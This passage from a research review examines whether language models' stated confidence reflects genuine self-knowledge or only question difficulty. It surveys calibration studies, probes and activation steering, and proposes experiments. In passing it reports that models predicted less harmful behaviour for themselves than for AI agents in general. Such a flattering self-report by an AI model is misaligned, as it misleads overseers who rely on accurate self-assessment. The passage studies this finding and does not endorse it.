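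ConfTuner gives similar evidence for confidence written as numbers. On HotpotQA, Li and colleagues found that Llama's confidence ranked its answers almost as well when stated before the answer as after it, so almost all the useful information was available before the model answered. The order mattered more on GSM8K, where the AUROC was 0.624 when confidence came before the answer and 0.701 when it came after. Confidence stated first can't depend on checking the answer, but it could depend on either question difficulty or the model's own state.

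### Rating another model's answers

According to Kapoor and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues suggested that models are best at evaluating their own answers, and linked uncertainty estimation to self-knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found a counterexample, in which Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC when rating Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama 2 7B did when rating its own.

Li and colleagues then trained Llama with ConfTuner to rate answers from GPT-4o, a much more capable model, and compared its ratings with GPT-4o's own.

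| Test | ECE, GPT-4o | ECE, trained Llama | AUROC, GPT-4o | AUROC, trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.261 | 0.111 | 0.702 | 0.721 |
| GSM8K | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.528 | 0.541 |
| TriviaQA | 0.134 | 0.108 | 0.615 | 0.623 |
| StrategyQA | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.524 | 0.649 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.603 | 0.604 |
| Average | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.595 | 0.628 |

Llama's average ECE was much lower, but most of its advantage in ranking came from StrategyQA. On the other four tests, its AUROC was only 0.01 higher on average. Llama also had the advantage of training on this task, which GPT-4o had not, so the comparison doesn't show how a trained GPT-4o would do. It does show that a trained model can judge another model's answers better than that model can without training, which is useful for anyone who can't fine-tune a commercial model.

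General ability can also hide a real advantage in judging one's own answers. Suppose that judge j's score on model t's answers is

$$S_{jt} = \mu + k_j + d_t + \delta\,[j=t],$$

where k_j is the judge's skill, d_t is how easy the target's answers are to judge, and δ is the extra benefit when judge and target are the same model. With two models A and B,

$$\delta = \tfrac12\,(S_{AA}+S_{BB}-S_{AB}-S_{BA}).$$

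In an invented example, Llama scores 0.70 on its own answers and 0.66 on Mistral's, while Mistral scores 0.76 on its own and 0.72 on Llama's. Mistral beats Llama on Llama's answers, yet δ is 0.04, so both models have some privileged information. Mistral's higher score on Llama's answers is therefore compatible with either explanation until all four scores are considered.

### Generalized Correctness Models

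In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own correctness on MMLU and, separately, each other's, using the probability of the word "yes" as the confidence. When the models could see the answers they were judging, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scored 78.3%.

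They then hid the answers so that knowing the right answer would help less. Qwen and Llama were about equally good at predicting each model's results. For Llama's answers, Llama predicted correctly 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%.

Those two figures are about what predicting success every time would have achieved, since Llama itself answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. If neither judge can beat that baseline, we can't tell from the tie whether one of them has extra information. Xiao and colleagues report similar patterns with other models and without training, so their argument doesn't depend on these two figures alone.

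In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models at once and compared this general predictor with versions each trained on one target model's answers.

| Model whose answers they rated | AUROC, trained on that model only | AUROC, general predictor | ECE, trained on that model only | ECE, general predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
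| Phi-3-mini, not in the general training set | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B, not in the general training set | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

Qwen3-8B judged its own answers better after training on answers from eight models than after training on its own alone. For Phi-3-mini, training on other models' answers worked better than training on its own. The general predictor, trained on all eight models' answers, had about eight times as much data as each specialised one, which probably explains part of its lead. But if confidence depended mainly on facts specific to one model, data from other models should have helped much less.

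Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see which ones the predictor used. Adding the chosen answer option to the question raised the general predictor's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Adding the full response helped further, partly because its wording contains clues, such as "I believe the answer is 4" rather than "4". Removing the name of the answering model reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so the predictor could rank answers almost as well without it.

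This is good evidence that predicting correctness on such questions is largely a general skill. But the confidence came from a token's probability, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained to write percentages learns the same general skill.

### When models find the same things hard

An outsider can do well for a simple reason: language models tend to find the same subjects difficult. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how much of a model's behaviour is its own. They took the correlation r between one model's results and the average results of other models, divided it by c, the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, and computed

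$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2.$$

This is the share of reliable variation that the other models don't explain. It was about 0.04 for accuracy across MMLU subjects, so even perfect self-knowledge would add very little there to a good list of which subjects are hard for models. For some tests of how models behave as agents, the share was about 0.97.

They then asked 12 model configurations from six companies to predict their own results on nine evaluations, most of them about behaviour such as giving in to pressure or breaking rules. The table shows correlations between predicted and measured results, first for accuracy on MMLU subjects and then averaged over all the evaluations.

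| Source of the prediction | MMLU accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the task | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.62 | 0.35 |
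| Average measured results of other models | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions improved predictions a lot, but asking models about themselves instead of about AI agents in general did not. The average of other models' predictions did better still, though averaging also removes noise that remains in a single model's predictions. In a fairer comparison that used one model's predictions at a time, they correlated only slightly more with that model's own results (0.27) than with other models' results (0.25).

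Models predicted less harmful behaviour and higher accuracy when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. A flattering general picture of AI assistants could therefore contribute to overconfidence, although the models in this experiment predicted average accuracy on 20 questions per subject, not the chance that one answer was right.

The models in these comparisons had no training in self-prediction. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions of the behaviour in the training data, but it didn't consistently improve the models' predictions of their own accuracy on MMLU.

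### Signs of a private signal

The case for self-knowledge is stronger when the target is a single response. Binder, Chua and colleagues had earlier trained models to predict properties of their own responses, in *Looking Inward*, and took the results as evidence of privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with 30,000 examples, each a question about a feature of the response the model would give to a prompt, such as its second word.

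On new categories of behaviour, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Always choosing the most common option would score 43.2%. Three other models also improved, by 9 to 36 points. The same training barely changed their ability to predict broader tendencies. The average correlation for Llama's self-reports went from 0.18 to 0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the activations that produce a model's next response already contain information about that response, so training only has to connect this information to the prediction. On their account, no one set of activations contains information about how often the model behaves in a certain way across many situations. If they are right, it should be easier to train a model to state its confidence in one answer than to describe its overall abilities accurately.

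Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models use information about their own leanings when deciding whether to answer. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option and the confidence it stated separately. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

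Confidence predicted abstention far better than alternatives such as the question's difficulty and meaning, with an effect about ten times as large. Difficulty was measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly in 20 attempts, and features of meaning were taken from text embeddings. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a direction associated with high confidence to the activations reduced abstention and subtracting it increased abstention, which is evidence that confidence affects abstention causally.

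So these models weren't abstaining just because a question looked hard. But stated confidence can affect a model's behaviour without being an especially accurate measure of whether its answers are right. It helped predict abstention in all four models, even though it was worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yax and colleagues' results suggest something similar about trained models, whose confidence on unfamiliar subjects followed the consistency of their answers more closely than their accuracy.

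### Information that doesn't reach the number

A model might also have useful information about its own reliability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar compared their probe for Qwen2.5-7B's success rate with a second probe that predicted its stated confidence. On new questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in success rate and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

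Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and different probe directions can fit the same data almost equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, and measured the angles between the two sets. The average angle was between 76.0° and 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random sets. The information about accuracy and stated confidence thus overlapped little more than it would by chance.

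The relationship also depended on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar asked the model only for a confidence, the direction for high confidence became somewhat aligned with the direction for high accuracy, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked for a confidence and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". But they asked for the confidence first and read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the instruction to solve the problem must have caused the change, not the reasoning itself.

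A probe that reads Qwen's activations before Qwen answers might be detecting that Qwen has the relevant knowledge, or just that the question is hard. Training a second probe on a different model's activations for the same questions would help tell these two apart. If the second probe predicted Qwen's success rate equally well, there would be no reason to call the information self-knowledge.

Miao and Ungar steered the stated confidence by adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations. For each question, they chose the multiple so that the expected stated confidence matched their probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These results show that stated confidence is easy to control, but a separate program had to use the probe's prediction to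 set it.

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues) found a similar separation when models express uncertainty in ordinary language. A single direction in the activations controlled how uncertain a model sounded, and it correlated only moderately with how much the meaning of the model's answers varied.

A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without ranking its predictions any better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the probabilities that a forecasting model wrote about its own predictions. The two ranked the predictions about equally well (AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the written probabilities), but the probe had a lower calibration error (ECE of 0.044, versus 0.093). Predictions to which the model gave 93% were right only 70% of the time. A simple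 correction fitted to past results might have closed most of the calibration gap without any hidden knowledge about particular questions.

Stated confidence can also lose information by ignoring the answer. Miao and Ungar cite *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2026), which identified this "answer-independence" as a cause of overconfidence and proposed fine-tuning to correct it. A model with this problem would write much the same number after "Sydney" as after "Canberra". Labels based on the question alone would teach a model to do this. Miao and Ungar also cite a study by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) in which models stored confidence information at positions next to the answer and retrieved it later. Those models had the information available when they stated their confidence, but the number may not have made full use of it.

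### Fine-tuning on a probe's predictions

If a model has information about whether its response is right but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it, a probe can supply the confidence labels for fine-tuning. In 2026, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* tested this with PT-CSFT (probe-targeted confidence-calibrated supervised fine-tuning). A linear probe estimates from the model's activations whether its response is right. LoRA fine-tuning then trains the model to state that estimate as its confidence.

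The experiments covered eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the models' average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%, while probes of seven of them had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, the trained confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so some trained models did better than the probe that supplied their labels.

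In a model with 70 billion parameters, two stages of training closed only 66% of the gap, reaching an AUROC of 0.797. This improvement appeared only when a program read the probabilities of the confidence tokens, so someone reading the text alone would not have seen it.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to locate the change. Patching at the position where the model writes its confidence transferred most of the effect in both directions (91% and 89%), while patching mid-question had no effect beyond chance. The answers stayed the same in 83% of cases. The paper interprets this as a repaired connection between information the model already had and the number it writes, but it did not trace the effect to particular components.

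These results make it quite plausible that fine-tuning improves access to existing information instead of creating it, but they don't establish what that information is about. A probe can pick up how difficult the question is, whether the answer looks wrong, or a fact about the model's own state, and fine-tuning on the probe's predictions would pass on any of these.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

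To test whether stated confidence reflects a model's own knowledge or only question difficulty, researchers could give the same questions to two models with different knowledge and keep only those that exactly one model gets right. Each model would state its confidence before answering, so it would have no answer to check. If both models had learned only how hard questions look, the one that went on to answer correctly would have the higher confidence half the time. If their confidence also reflected their own knowledge, this should happen more than half the time.

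Each model would need the same number of questions that only it answers correctly, and researchers would have to correct for one model being more confident overall. They would also have to rule out simple differences between subjects. If one model is better at law and the other at medicine, both could have learned this from their labels without any information about individual facts. Comparing questions within narrow topics would make that explanation less likely.

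Researchers could also train model A on its own success rates and a copy of A on model B's, then test both on A's answers. If the copy does equally well, A's own labels contained no extra information that the training could use. Xiao and colleagues' result with Phi-3-mini comes close to this, but the judge was Qwen3-8B, which had no privileged access to Phi. A cleaner version would train Qwen3-8B only on the seven other models' answers and then have it judge its own.

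The copy trained on B's labels might instead state confidence that follows A's accuracy more closely than B's on questions where the two differ. In that case, the copy would have learned from B's record to report something about itself. Question difficulty would be a poor explanation for this result, because the labels reflected which questions were difficult for B.

Teaching the model a new fact would change its knowledge while leaving the question exactly the same. Researchers could invent people and places, teach the model facts about half of them without mentioning confidence, and ask about all of them before and after. For stated confidence c, the effect is

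$$(c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}})_{\text{taught}}-(c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}})_{\text{untaught}}.$$

The subtraction is necessary because fine-tuning on new facts can change a model's confidence on all questions, as it did in Prashant and colleagues' experiments. The effect should be positive if confidence depends on whether the model knows the fact, and about zero if it depends only on how hard the question looks.

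Putting the fact in the prompt is a weaker test than storing it in the model's weights, where an outsider can't see it. Kadavath and colleagues' model became more confident when the prompt contained a relevant article, but any outsider who saw the article would have done the same. The facts should also be invented, because another model might already have learned real ones.

Researchers could also teach the model some facts incorrectly, for example by training it on the wrong date for a little-known treaty. If the model's stated confidence reflects what it has learned, that confidence should rise as much for the false date as for a true one. Such a model would have self-knowledge and state its confidence faithfully, but it would be more confident in a wrong answer than before this training.
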